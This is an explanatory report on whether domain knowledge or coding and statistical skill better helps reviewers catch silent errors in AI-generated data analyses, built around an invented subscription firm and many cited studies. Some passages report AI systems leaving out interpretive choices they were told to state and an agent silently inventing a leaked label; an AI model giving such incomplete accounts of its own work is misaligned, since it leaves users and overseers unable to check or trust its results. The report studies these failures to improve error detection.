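# Domain Knowledge and Technical Skill in Catching Errors in AI-Generated Data Analyses

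## What has to be caught, and which two kinds of knowledge might catch it?

An AI analysis is a data query, calculation, model or report that an AI system produces, along with its code and explanation. A user types a question in ordinary language. The system writes a short program, often in Python or SQL (the standard language for querying databases), runs it on the data and returns a figure with a short explanation of how it got there. If the program crashes, the user sees an error message and knows to try again. A silent error is a mistake that triggers no error message, so the analysis still runs and looks complete.

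For people who do not read code, the main concern is silent errors, which give a wrong result without any visible failure. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, a study of systems that turn questions into SQL, call a failed query safe for such users because they can see that it failed. The dangerous query runs and returns a plausible but wrong number. The software's status reports are little help. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long data analyses, warns in its grading instructions that a run with the status "success" can still be wrong in meaning. Human analysts make silent errors too. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), which compares AI and human reviewers of scientific analyses, describes code that ran without an error message but fitted a model to simulated data instead of the real data, which made the benchmark figure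 in the report meaningless.

Two kinds of knowledge might help a reviewer notice errors. Domain knowledge is knowledge of the business or science the data describe, including plausible values, causes and the meaning of terms. Technical skill is the ability to read and write analysis code and to judge statistical methods. A reviewer may have one without the other. For example, a sales manager who has followed the same monthly figures for ten years may never have written code, and a newly hired data scientist who reads SQL fluently may not know that the company gives away free trials. In the following sections, a domain professional is someone like the sales manager, who has domain knowledge of the data under review but little technical skill.

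Technical skill consists of two skills, coding and statistics. Many programmers can write a correct database query but don't know when a significance test is valid, and some good statisticians have never used SQL. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on causal inference and digital experiments, lists statistical, computational and domain knowledge separately among the things that help people recognize analytical errors, without ranking them.

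Which knowledge matters more became a practical question with self-service analytics, in which staff get answers from company data without asking an analyst. In *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) describe an AI agent that queries a platform of 70,000 datasets to answer plain-language questions from employees in finance, sales, engineering and research. They warn that faulty joins and unhandled missing values "can silently invalidate results", and quote an employee who struggles to tell similar tables apart because some include logged-out users and some do not. An analyst writing the query by hand would have a chance to catch such problems. If the AI writes it and a finance manager reads the answer, the manager's knowledge of the business may be the only check left. There is reason to doubt that check, because marketing and sales professionals in a study by Virk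 and Liu (2025), *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, missed even flaws that take no technical knowledge to see.

### A subscription firm and three errors

The example throughout is an invented firm that sells subscriptions, takes in 1,200,000 euros a month and has 40,000 paying customers. Its monthly revenue per customer is therefore 1,200,000 / 40,000 = 30 euros. A manager asks an AI system for this figure, and later asks whether customers on one price plan pay more than those on another. Three things go wrong, on separate occasions.

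| Error | What the AI system did | What it returned |
|---|---|---|
| A | Joined the payments table to a second table in a way that duplicated every payment | 2,400,000 / 40,000 = 60 euros |
| B | Counted 10,000 people on free trials as customers | 1,200,000 / 50,000 = 24 euros |
| C | Compared the two plans with a test that treats each monthly payment as a separate customer | Correct averages, far too much certainty |

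Error A involves a join, which matches rows of one table with rows of another, for instance payments with customer addresses. If every customer has two addresses on file, each payment appears twice in the result, and the sum of the payments doubles. The query runs without an error because duplicating rows is sometimes what the user wants.

Suppose the comparison in Error C covers a year, so that each customer contributes twelve payments. If a customer pays 30 euros every month, twelve rows contain no more information than one. The usual formula for the standard error (the expected size of the chance error in an average) divides by the square root of the number of independent observations. Counting all twelve payments as independent therefore makes the standard error too small by a factor of √12, about 3.5, at least when customers pay the same amount each month. A margin of error that should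 be ±0.70 euros then appears as ±0.20. If the plans differ by 0.50 euros, the manager sees a firm finding, although the data are compatible with no difference.

### Definition errors, procedure errors and omissions

Error B is a definition error, a correct calculation of the wrong quantity because a term was given the wrong meaning. In this case, the manager's definition of "customer" differed from the system's. Errors A and C are procedure errors, which are wrong operations on the data, such as a join that duplicates rows or an unsuitable statistical test. An omission is something the analysis needed but left out. For example, one of the AI analyses that Virk and Liu showed their participants tried to explain sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays.

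Researchers have long made similar distinctions between spreadsheet errors, and Panko (2008) reviews several in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*. In 1993, Galletta and colleagues separated "domain errors", in formulas that required knowledge of accounting, from "device errors" such as typing slips. In 1996, Panko and Halverson sorted errors into mechanical slips, faulty logic and omissions, and divided faulty logic by whether the builder had misunderstood the subject (accounting, say) or had reasoned badly. *BuySideFlow* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents doing investment research, makes a similar distinction. It has one error code for miscalculated business metrics and another for joins that the agent got wrong despite understanding the fields correctly.

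The categories can overlap. Virk and Liu label flaws as technical, domain or neither, and allow a flaw more than one label. They count leaving out the delayed effect of advertising as both technical and domain. Definition errors are also difficult because the wording of a request may not settle what the right answer is. Xu, Lin and Ma give the example of an "average rental price per day" for two films, one at 6 dollars for two days and one at 6 dollars for six days. Averaging the films' daily prices gives 2.00 dollars, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives 1.50. Both readings are sound, and a bare "2.00" doesn't show that anyone chose between them. Whether it is an error depends on what the person asking meant.

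### Reviewers find traces, not causes

Reviewers can't see what caused an error. They have a figure, some labels, an explanation and perhaps the code, and they find an error by the traces it leaves in these. So it doesn't follow that coders will catch coding errors and business people will catch business errors.

Error A has a purely technical cause, but its trace is a figure of 60 euros, which anyone who knows the firm's prices can recognize as wrong. The reverse also happens. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* reports, among other errors, a frequency setting of 365 for data on trading days, although a year has only about 252 of them. This error comes from missing a fact about markets, but its trace is a number in a line of code. A trader who never opens the code won't see it, and a programmer who knows little about stock exchanges may not notice that it is wrong.

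The best direct illustration is in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), a study in which 22 professionals checked analyses by Code Interpreter, OpenAI's 2023 data-analysis tool. One analysis counted the flights arriving in a city. The AI had applied its filters in the wrong order and counted rows of bookings instead of distinct flights. Five participants reviewed it. One, a strategist who worked mostly in spreadsheets, became suspicious because "2800 flights felt like a lot" for a day. A data analyst and a software engineer noticed from the written explanation that the steps were out of order. Another software engineer doubted the result at first, but checked it against the explanation and the code and decided it looked more or less right. In a different task, the clue was the label *Jurassic World* in a list of the most profitable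 Bollywood films. These are anecdotes from a small study, and the errors of a 2023 tool don't show how often current systems fail. They do show that people can find fault with the same analysis in different ways, and that someone who can read the code may still miss the error.

Spreadsheet auditors ran into the same limit. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, explain that when they found a wrong formula they could rarely tell whether sloppy typing, ignorance of the subject or ignorance of Excel had caused it, so they gave up on sorting errors by cause. Panko describes an experiment in which three people added expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them. One researcher classed this as faulty logic and the other as a slip of the hand, and nothing in the spreadsheets showed which was right.

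People may also miss a trace that is in plain view. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data contained no record of who had left. Without guidance, the agent invented a stand-in for leaving from certain columns and then predicted it from those same columns, a circular procedure known as label leakage. The resulting accuracy was about 0.90 or higher, which should look suspicious to anyone who has tried to forecast resignations. Of the 15 notebooks that contained a trained model, 11 had the leak.

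Omissions are hard to catch because they may leave no wrong line or odd figure to notice, so the reviewer has to know already what should be there. Panko cites a study by Allwood of students solving mathematical problems, in which skipped steps made up only 9% of the 327 errors. The students spontaneously noticed none of them, so skipped steps made up 29% of the errors left in the finished work. In Panko's own 1999 inspection experiment, reviewers also detected omissions much less often than other errors. AI reviewers seem to have the same weakness. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions.

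### Measuring who catches more

The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds. Computing it requires knowing how many errors there are, which nobody knows in ordinary work. Experimenters therefore use planted errors, which they insert themselves. These errors may be unrealistic, and Litvak points out that nobody knows how his 100 planted errors compare with the errors in real papers.

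A detection rate means little without a count of false alarms, which are correct results that the reviewer marks as wrong. If 4 of 20 results are faulty, a reviewer who flags all 20 has a detection rate of 100% but raises 16 false alarms, so the review doesn't help anyone tell the faulty results from the sound ones. A reviewer who flags three of the faulty results and one sound one is much more useful, despite a detection rate of 75%. In Litvak's test the systems caught between 30 and 71 errors each, but he did not measure false alarms, so the ranking could partly reflect how readily each system flags errors. Xu, Lin and Ma guard against this in their scoring by giving a model credit for pointing out an ambiguity in an open request and penalizing it for raising the same ambiguity when the wording already resolves it.

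Human reviewers also raise many points that turn out not to be errors. Powell and colleagues had two researchers audit each of 25 working spreadsheets, then checked every suspected error with the person who had built the spreadsheet. The researchers raised 381 issues, of which the builders confirmed 117 as errors. The other 264 were not all false alarms, because some were poor practice. Still, counting every issue raised as an error would have overstated the number of errors found more than threefold.

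To compare domain knowledge with technical skill fairly, a study has to measure the two separately. Suppose a firm's data scientists find eight of ten planted errors and its managers find five. The data scientists may have found more because they can read code, or because after years at the firm they also know about the free trials. To separate these explanations, the study can score each person on both kinds of knowledge, or compare groups that match on one and differ on the other. It also has to classify the planted errors and report a detection rate for each kind. One group could easily do better on ten errors like A and the other on ten errors like B, so an overall average would mostly reflect which kind the experimenters planted.

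Several of the studies closest to the question fall short of this, usually because they were designed to answer a different question. Ma and colleagues measure expertise with a single score from 28 survey items, which cover statistics and modelling but also business insight and communication. The items correlated at 0.56 on average, so people strong in one area tended to be strong in the others, and splitting the score afterwards would not cleanly separate the two kinds of knowledge in a group of 20. Virk and Liu recruited only people with no professional experience of programming or data science, so their study has no technical group for comparison. Gu and colleagues had participants with a wide range of coding skill, but the researchers chose the datasets, so the participants had mostly general knowledge of the subjects, such as flights and films.

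## How does knowing what numbers are plausible expose a wrong result, and when does it mislead?

Before the AI system answers, the manager of the subscription firm expects revenue per customer to be about 30 euros. This is a magnitude prior, the range in which a person expects a figure to fall before seeing it. Using it takes no code or statistics, so a domain professional can check every answer against it. Simple arithmetic shows which errors it almost always exposes and which it misses completely.

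### The test on the subscription example

A magnitude prior has two parts: the value m that the person thinks most likely, and the spread s, roughly the size of miss that they would regard as normal. The distance between a result x and the expectation, counted in spreads, is

z = |x − m| / s

and the person becomes suspicious when z exceeds about 2. Hardly anyone does this sum consciously. The strategist in Gu and colleagues' study who felt that 2,800 flights a day was a lot was using an informal version of it. The threshold of 2 is a convention from statistics. If the expectation follows a bell curve with s as its standard deviation, and the person judges their own uncertainty correctly, about 95% of correct results fall within two spreads. The remaining 5% cause false alarms, so even an ideal reviewer would question about one correct result in twenty.

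Suppose two people both expect the figure to be 30 euros. An insider who has seen it every month for years has a spread of 4 euros around that expectation, while an outsider with a rough idea of what subscriptions cost has a spread of 20 euros.

| Result | Distance for the insider | Distance for the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Error A: 60 euros | 7.5 spreads | 1.5 spreads |
| Error B: 24 euros | 1.5 spreads | 0.3 spreads |
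| Error C: correct averages | nothing odd to see | nothing odd to see |
| A true rise to 42 euros | 3 spreads | 0.6 spreads |

The insider will almost certainly notice the doubled payments in error A, while the outsider assumes from the 60 euros that the service is somewhat expensive. Neither notices error B, which counts free-trial users as customers. Error C leaves the averages correct and distorts only the margin of error, and few managers have a sense of how large that should be.

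Whether the insider notices an error depends on how far it moves the figure, whatever its cause. The insider accepts anything from 22 to 38 euros without checking further, so an error has to move the figure by more than 8 euros, or 27%, to attract attention. Error A moves it far more than that because every customer had two addresses on file. If only one customer in five had two, the same faulty join would give 36 euros, which is 1.5 spreads from the expectation, and the insider would accept it.

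Showing more of the calculation gives the insider more numbers to compare with what they expect. Error B looks harmless in the ratio, but the ratio was calculated from a count of 50,000 customers. If the manager expects 40,000 with a spread of 2,000, that count is 5 spreads above the expected value. A person may have a vague expectation of one quantity and a precise expectation of another, so an AI analysis that returns only the final figure may hide the number that would have revealed the error.

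The last row of the table shows how the insider's expectation can mislead. Suppose revenue per customer really has risen to 42 euros. The insider, who expects 30, would raise a false alarm. If the AI system also counted the 10,000 free-trial users as customers, it would divide the revenue of 42 × 40,000 = 1,680,000 euros by 50,000 and get 33.60 euros. The insider would accept this wrong figure because it is less than one spread from 30. The outsider would accept both figures, which is no better as a check but at least doesn't push the firm towards the wrong one.

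### How likely is a surprising figure to be wrong?

A surprising figure has two explanations, an error or a surprising world, and Bayes' rule weighs them against each other. Let p be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong. Let f(x) be how likely the figure x would be if the analysis were correct, which is just the reviewer's magnitude prior. Let g(x) be how likely it would be if the analysis were wrong. Then

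P(wrong, given x) = p·g(x) / [p·g(x) + (1 − p)·f(x)]

Choosing g is hard because nobody knows in advance what wrong results will look like. If we assume they are spread evenly between 0 and 120 euros, g is 1/120, or about 0.0083 per euro. The insider's bell curve has a height of about 0.0011 at 42 euros, so a result of 42 is about 7.5 times as likely from a wrong analysis as from a correct one. If the AI errs in 10% of its answers, the odds of an error before seeing the figure are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 7.5 gives odds of about 0.84 to 1, or a 46% chance that the result is wrong.

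| Figure the insider sees | AI wrong in 2% of answers | AI wrong in 10% | AI wrong in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 euros | 0.5% | 3% | 10% |
| 42 euros | 13% | 46% | 76% |
| 60 euros | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The figure of 42 is probably a mistake if it comes from an AI that errs in 30% of its answers, but it probably reflects something real about the business if the AI errs in only 2%. A manager who learned to distrust surprising figures from an unreliable system, and keeps doing so after the system improves, will spend more and more time disputing correct results.

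The outsider knows less about which figures are plausible, so a figure of 60 euros is weaker evidence of a mistake. If the AI errs in 10% of its answers, seeing that figure raises the outsider's estimate of the chance of an error only to about one in eight.

In the row for 24 euros, a figure close to expectations lowers the manager's estimated chance of error from 10% to 3%. In error B that figure is wrong, so the magnitude prior has made the manager more confident in a wrong answer. How much reassurance a plausible figure should give depends on g. If the AI's typical mistakes shift a figure only slightly, wrong results cluster near the right one and plausibility is weak evidence of correctness. Assuming an even spread from 0 to 120 euros makes the test look more reliable than it would be with such mistakes.

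Reviewers also have to guess p, and their guesses vary widely. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with the help of an AI that sometimes gave wrong advice. Those who noticed errors later estimated how often the AI had erred. Among them, people the researchers had warned about errors gave an average estimate of 24.4%, and the others gave 20.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Estimates varied much more within the warned group, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. A reviewer one standard deviation below that group's average would put p at about 7%, and a reviewer one standard deviation above it would put p at about 41%. In the subscription example, the first reviewer should give the figure of 42 euros a 38% chance of being wrong, and the second should give it 84%.

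Professionals don't combine the two sources of information as Bayes' rule prescribes, either. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which radiologists assessed cases with and without AI predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated the AI's judgment and their own as independent when the two overlapped. The second mistake is easy to make with business data. Suppose the manager's expectation comes from last year's reports, which also counted free-trial users as customers. The manager then expects 24 euros, and an AI analysis with the same error seems to confirm it. The agreement is very little evidence that the figure is right, because both figures rest on the same wrong count, and a correct analysis showing 30 euros would look wrong.

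### Where expectations come from

Anyone can recognize some implausible numbers. Płoński, who develops an AI data analyst, gives an example in *AI Generated Code Looked Right, but the Data Was Wrong* (2026). He asked his system to load a table of diabetes patients. The ordinary one-line command ran without an error, and the table had a believable 768 rows and 9 columns. But the first patient was listed as having 148 pregnancies. An extra comma in the file had made the software treat the first value of each row as a row label, which moved every other value one column to the left. The 148 was the patient's glucose level, and the age column contained zeros and ones that recorded whether each patient had diabetes.

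Nobody needs medical training to reject 148 pregnancies. Reading the code would not have helped much, because the fault was in the file and Płoński says he would probably have written the same command himself. If the mistake had instead swapped two blood values with similar ranges, perhaps only someone who reads laboratory results for a living would have noticed.

Płoński's AI system also flagged the very high average number of pregnancies, after receiving a second instruction to check whether the output of its code made sense. This is one example on a vendor's blog, so it doesn't show how often such checks succeed. It suggests that a human reviewer adds least where the expectation is common knowledge, since an AI system can apply the same expectation to its own output. A general AI model lacks the subscription firm's prices and last month's customer count unless someone supplies them.

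Other expectations are hard to acquire without working in the field. A newcomer might well have welcomed the suspiciously high accuracy of the employee-turnover models in Ma and colleagues' study. Experienced modellers are the most likely to have a magnitude prior for how well a statistical model performs. From fitting many models, they have priors about accuracies, error margins and sample sizes, much as the manager has them about revenue.

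Auditing has a formal procedure for forming expectations. ISA 520, the international standard on analytical procedures, requires auditors who use these procedures as evidence to develop an expectation of the recorded amount (m), judge whether it is precise enough to reveal a serious misstatement (s), and decide how large a difference they will accept without investigating (the threshold). For example, before looking at a landlord's ledger, an auditor might multiply 40 flats by a monthly rent of 800 euros and by 12 months to get an expected rental income of 384,000 euros.

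An expectation calculated this way has an advantage over a remembered one because it uses current figures. Suppose 60% of the subscription firm's customers pay 25 euros and 40% pay 37.50. The expected average is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 37.50 = 30 euros. If the firm raises both prices by 40%, the same calculation gives 42 euros. A manager who still expects last year's 30 will mistake the correct 42 for an error. Working from the current price list avoids this false alarm. Remembered figures go out of date when the business changes, which is also when people are most likely to ask for a new analysis.

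It also matters when a person forms their expectation, since someone who has already seen the answer may adjust their expectation to fit it. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI scores for teaching videos, guards against this by having 12 experts rate all 12 videos before seeing any AI score. In the second round, the experts see the AI's scores, some of which the experimenters have deliberately changed by at least two points. The experts state how far they agree with the AI and may revise their own scores. The first round records each expert's expectation, so researchers can distinguish an expert who never disagreed with the AI from one who disagreed and then gave way.

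### People question unwelcome results more than welcome ones

The main objection to relying on plausibility is that it makes the expectation the standard of truth, so people accept wrong results that fit without checking them and demand justification for correct results that don't. AI analysis can make this worse because asking again takes almost no effort. Suppose the true figure is 42 euros, but a manager expects one between 22 and 38 and tells the system to redo the analysis until the answer "looks right". Every answer the manager would accept is then wrong. The system could produce the correct figure nine times and a faulty one on the tenth attempt, and the board would see only the faulty one.

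People have preferences about results as well as expectations. A sales director, for example, wants the campaign to have worked. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for cases where the desire for a particular conclusion influences how someone handles evidence, and one influential experiment suggests that skill with numbers makes it worse.

In that experiment, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented study and a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Some participants read that the study had tested a skin cream, and others that it had compared cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers kept the four numbers the same but swapped the column headings for some participants, so the correct conclusion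 was that the cream or the ban worked in some versions and made things worse in others.

The table is easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a version in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. Among cities without gun control, it rose in 107 and fell in 21. Comparing 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, makes gun control look harmful. The right comparison is between proportions. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223/298) and 84% of those without (107/128), so the cities with gun control did better. Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

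Overall, 59% of participants answered incorrectly. With the skin cream, more numerate people did much better, and 75% of those in the top tenth on numeracy found the right answer. With the gun ban, only 57% of equally numerate people did. On that problem, people with high numeracy were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer if it suited their politics than if it didn't. Among people with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people stop at the shortcut when it gives a pleasing answer and do the harder calculation when it doesn't.

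This finding has not held up well. If it were right, it would count against technical skill as a safeguard, because a statistician reviewing an AI analysis would look for faults mainly in unwelcome results and would be better at finding them than a manager who hoped for the same result.

Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found motivated reasoning overall but no sign that numeracy increased it. When they made participants consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, more numerate participants were more likely to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. A guest post published by Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether their experiment was a fair replication. The original researchers also argued that small samples of easily recruited volunteers could not resolve the question.

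Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) answered that complaint in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, twice the size of the original, registered their analysis in advance and checked with one of the original researchers that the sample was good enough. Each participant interpreted a table with the original numbers about one of five contested topics, including gun control. Higher numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether or not the correct answer was politically welcome. On gun control the pattern was the reverse of the original, with politics making a clear difference to the less numerate half and very little to the more numerate half, but the difference between the halves was not statistically significant. Stagnaro and colleagues count one earlier independent replication that succeeded,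 in Australia, six that failed and three with mixed results. A later experiment, *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, also found that people favoured evidence that suited their views, but could not determine whether numeracy changed that tendency.

So it looks doubtful that clever reviewers are a special danger, but people still scrutinize results unevenly. In Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their politics. After the researchers accounted for prior beliefs about the facts, the political difference was still 8 points, and there was a separate 6-point difference depending on whether the result matched what the person already believed. That rather modest 6-point difference is the closest of these to the effect of a magnitude prior, because it concerns expectation rather than political loyalty.

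The original experiment contains a larger hint of the same effect. After allowing for politics and numeracy, participants were about 26 points better at the gun-ban problem when the right answer was that crime increased. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this. They suggest that many people of all political views expected a gun ban not to work, and so found it easier to read the table correctly when it matched that expectation.

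These participants were interpreting a table whose numbers they could take as given, not reviewing an AI analysis, and most had no professional stake in the answer. A sales director whose bonus depends on the result may be more biased, or may be more careful because a mistake would have serious consequences. The experiments don't show which, but they make it unlikely that numeracy alone would remove the bias.

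### Feeling like an expert can make the range too narrow

An insider's spread of 4 euros is useful only if the insider knows the figure that well. Someone who believes their spread is 4 euros when it should be 8 will become suspicious of results more than 8 euros from the expected value, which is only one real spread away. About 32% of correct results lie further out than that, and this person will dispute them with as much confidence as a genuine insider.

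Research on overclaiming, which means claiming to know things that don't exist, gives some reason to expect this. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, the psychologists Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning asked people how much they knew about personal finance and then whether they recognised a list of financial concepts, some of them invented. People who rated their own knowledge highly claimed to recognise more of the invented concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. A further study found the same link within particular subjects, with people who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaiming in biology.

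The 2015 experiments measured how expert people felt, although popular accounts took the result as a weakness of experts. In later work, the same researchers separated perceived expertise from actual knowledge. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, pooled 17 of their studies and found that people with more actual knowledge of a subject overclaimed less. Comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology found the same pattern, as did an experiment that manipulated expertise. The researchers call the protection modest, and it was strongest among people who thought of themselves as experts, the group most inclined to overclaim.

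For the subscription firm, this suggests that the manager with ten years of monthly figures is less of a concern than the colleague who has just moved from another product and still feels confident judging the numbers. That is an inference, since recognising invented terms is a different task from judging how much a revenue figure might vary. The studies do support relying on a record of how often a reviewer's sense of the numbers has been right, rather than on the reviewer's confidence in it.

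### Recognising a wrong number and overruling it

An accurate expectation doesn't help if the reviewer defers to the AI anyway. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10, when the work deserved either an 8 or a 2. The researchers also randomized whether the grade was said to come from a human colleague or an AI. Each teacher then graded the work, and the researchers measured how far that grade was from the fair one.

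A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.39 points off on average if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.59 points off if they thought an AI had, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, teachers were between 1.8 and 1.9 points off on average under either label, with no statistically detectable difference.

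The size of the remaining errors is at least as striking as the effect of the label. The teachers saw which of the student's five answers were marked correct, so they could work out the fair grade fairly easily. Yet their grades were still, on average, about half as far from the fair grade as the one they were shown. They graded too close to the grade they saw, whoever had supposedly given it. An auditor who writes down an expected balance before seeing the reported one has some protection against this bias.

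Because of that list, the experiment measures willingness to overrule a number that the reviewer has good reason to think is wrong, and provides little evidence on whether subject knowledge helps people detect errors. It also involved only one grade per teacher and no data analysis. Managers in a company could be more willing to overrule a wrong number, because they may care more about the firm's revenue than a survey participant cares about an imaginary student. They could also be less willing, because real analyses don't come with a list of which parts are correct.

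The extra deference to harsh AI grades appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or described themselves as good with technology. It was statistically indistinguishable from zero among less tech-confident teachers and among those who taught science and mathematics. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that some of these differences between groups are uncertain, and feeling confident with technology is not the same as being able to read code. Still, the result does not support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology are more likely to challenge it. The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Professionals can err in both directions, so a general instruction to trust AI less, or more, would help some of them and harm others.

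## Which errors can be caught only by someone who knows what the terms mean?

Error B, the count that included free-trial users, passed the manager's plausibility check. Someone reading the code might have missed it too, because the query divides revenue by a count of customers, as the manager asked, and the arithmetic is right. The answer is wrong only because this firm doesn't count trial users as customers, which is not stated in the result or the code.

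### How one question gets several correct answers

Suppose the manager asks, "How many active customers do we have?" The firm's data allow at least four answers.

| Meaning of "active customer" | Count | Monthly revenue per active customer |
|---|---|---|
| Has a paid subscription at the end of the month | 40,000 | 30.00 euros |
| Paid during the month, including 1,500 people who then cancelled | 41,500 | 28.92 euros |
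| Has a paid subscription or a free trial | 50,000 | 24.00 euros |
| Has a paid subscription and logged in during the month | 34,000 | 35.29 euros |

A database query needs an exact condition, so the AI system has to choose one meaning before writing it. It may base the choice on a column name, a note in the documentation or what companies usually do. Its code can then be correct for the meaning it chose. The insider won't notice the choice from the size of the result, because all four ratios lie between 22 and 38 euros, the range that the insider accepts without checking.

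A data engineer can get further by reading the query. If it counts every account with the status "active", the engineer might learn from the billing system that trial accounts have this status too. But the engineer still needs to know whether the firm wants trial accounts in the count. The query is right for a team planning server capacity, because trial users also put load on the servers, but wrong for the finance department, which doesn't want them counted.

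To catch a definition error, a reviewer has to know which meaning suits the question and find out which one the system used. The manager probably knows what finance means by "customer", but an answer of "50,000 active customers" doesn't show how the system defined the word.

Such choices can matter a great deal, even in the work of professional researchers. Xu and colleagues, whose text-to-SQL study supplied the earlier film-rental example, cite an influential finding that high public debt slows economic growth. The original analysis averaged growth within each country and then averaged the results across countries, so a single high-debt year in one country counted as much as a long run of them in another. When critics corrected the data and gave every year equal weight, average growth in high-debt countries came out at 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%, though part of that change came from the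 data corrections.

### How often do AI systems mention the choice?

Xu and colleagues tested four current models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered 204 sets of three requests, which drew on 12 databases. The requests in a set were worded identically, except that one left a calculation choice open and the other two each specified one reading of it. The researchers instructed the models to state any important assumption that the request did not settle, and to supply queries for other readings that the request supported. They ran the queries to score the answers, and used another AI model to judge whether each explanation mentioned the choice.

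When a request specified the reading, the models computed it correctly in 80–98% of the sets. They did much worse at reporting that an open request had two readings. In the sets where a model could compute both, Sonnet returned both for 58% of the open requests, GPT-6 Sol for 48%, Haiku for 31% and GPT-6 Luna for 15%. Across all 204 sets, the models failed to mention that there was a choice in 30–62% of cases, depending on the model.

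In 72–94% of the sets where a model left out a reading, the same model computed that reading correctly when asked for it directly, so weak coding doesn't explain the omissions. A system could therefore become much better at writing SQL and still produce as many definition errors.

The researchers built every set around an open choice, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary business questions contain one. The conditions were also favourable, because the prompt explicitly asked for assumptions.

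Xu and colleagues also used product documentation to see what commercial assistants show their users. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst does not answer a question that it classifies as ambiguous and offers alternatives instead. Databricks' Genie and Microsoft's Fabric data agent ask for clarification if the people who set them up configured them to. When these products do answer, they use one interpretation of the question and state it, for instance after the words "We interpreted your question as".

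A model's statement of its reading is useful to someone who knows the terms. In the experiment, when a model gave such a statement, it matched the model's SQL in 99–100% of responses. But the user can't learn from a description of one reading that there was another. If the subscription firm's system reports that it "counted all accounts with active status", a billing specialist may object at once, while a new manager will probably assume that is what "active customers" means.

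Showing every possible reading with its result would help more. Xu and colleagues built a method that lists the possible readings, answers each one and shows the alternatives beside the main answer. In their simulated conversations, it led to the right answer more often than asking a clarifying question did, and with fewer turns for the user. However, the simulated user always recognised the intended reading, and the study did not test people. A real manager who sees both 40,000 and 50,000 needs to know which one the firm uses.

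### Other reviewers can catch some of these errors

An unstated choice doesn't always change the answer. In BIRD, a standard collection of test questions for text-to-SQL systems, Xu and colleagues examined 664 questions that left a choice open and for which they could write a valid alternative query. The alternative changed the answer for 156 of them (23%), sometimes by a large amount. One question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia had a transaction with a partner bank called AB. BIRD's own query returns 2,260 because it counts an account again for every matching row. Counting each account once gives 55. For another question, about patients with a particular diagnosis and a normal protein level, the answer is 780 if the query counts laboratory records and 37 if it counts patients.

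Someone who doesn't know the terms could also find these errors. Anyone with a rough idea of the bank's size would question 2,260 accounts, and a programmer would see that the query counts rows after a join, as in error A. The choice is a borderline case between a definition error and a procedure error.

A question about schools in Riverside is harder for an outsider, because "Riverside" could mean the school district, the county or the city. Filtering by district gives six schools, by county sixty, and by city seven. Each query is a single ordinary filter, so none looks suspicious. Six and seven are so close that even a local official might not notice the difference. Error B also depends on what a word refers to, so a reviewer who doesn't know what the person asking meant cannot find it.

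Xu and colleagues left such cases out of their 204 sets because software can't determine from a reference query which other column a word might mean. They used AMBROSIA, an older set of questions written to have several readings, for evidence on ambiguous wording. Even when a model could answer a clear version of every reading, it returned all the readings for only 12–28% of the ambiguous questions.

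### Knowing the field and knowing the firm

Analysts had trouble with the meaning of data before AI wrote their queries. For *Goals, Process, and Challenges of Exploratory Data Analysis*, Wongsuphasawat, Liu and Heer (2019) interviewed 18 professional analysts about how they examine new data. Nine specialised in one subject, seven were consultants who worked across subjects, and two had done both. Most could program, but they usually lacked some of the knowledge they needed to interpret the data and detect errors, and had to ask other people. Ten dealt with the engineers or administrators who looked after the data. Thirteen had clients, who might check preliminary results against what they already knew.

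One consultant, a programmer, described seeing unusually high counts in a software product's usage data. He could not tell what they meant: "I could guess, but I'm not on the team, so I have no idea." This is one man's recollection, from a small study that recruited through the researchers' own contacts, but it shows that someone with technical skill can notice an odd result and still not know whether it is a mistake, a change in how the product recorded events or a real rise in use.

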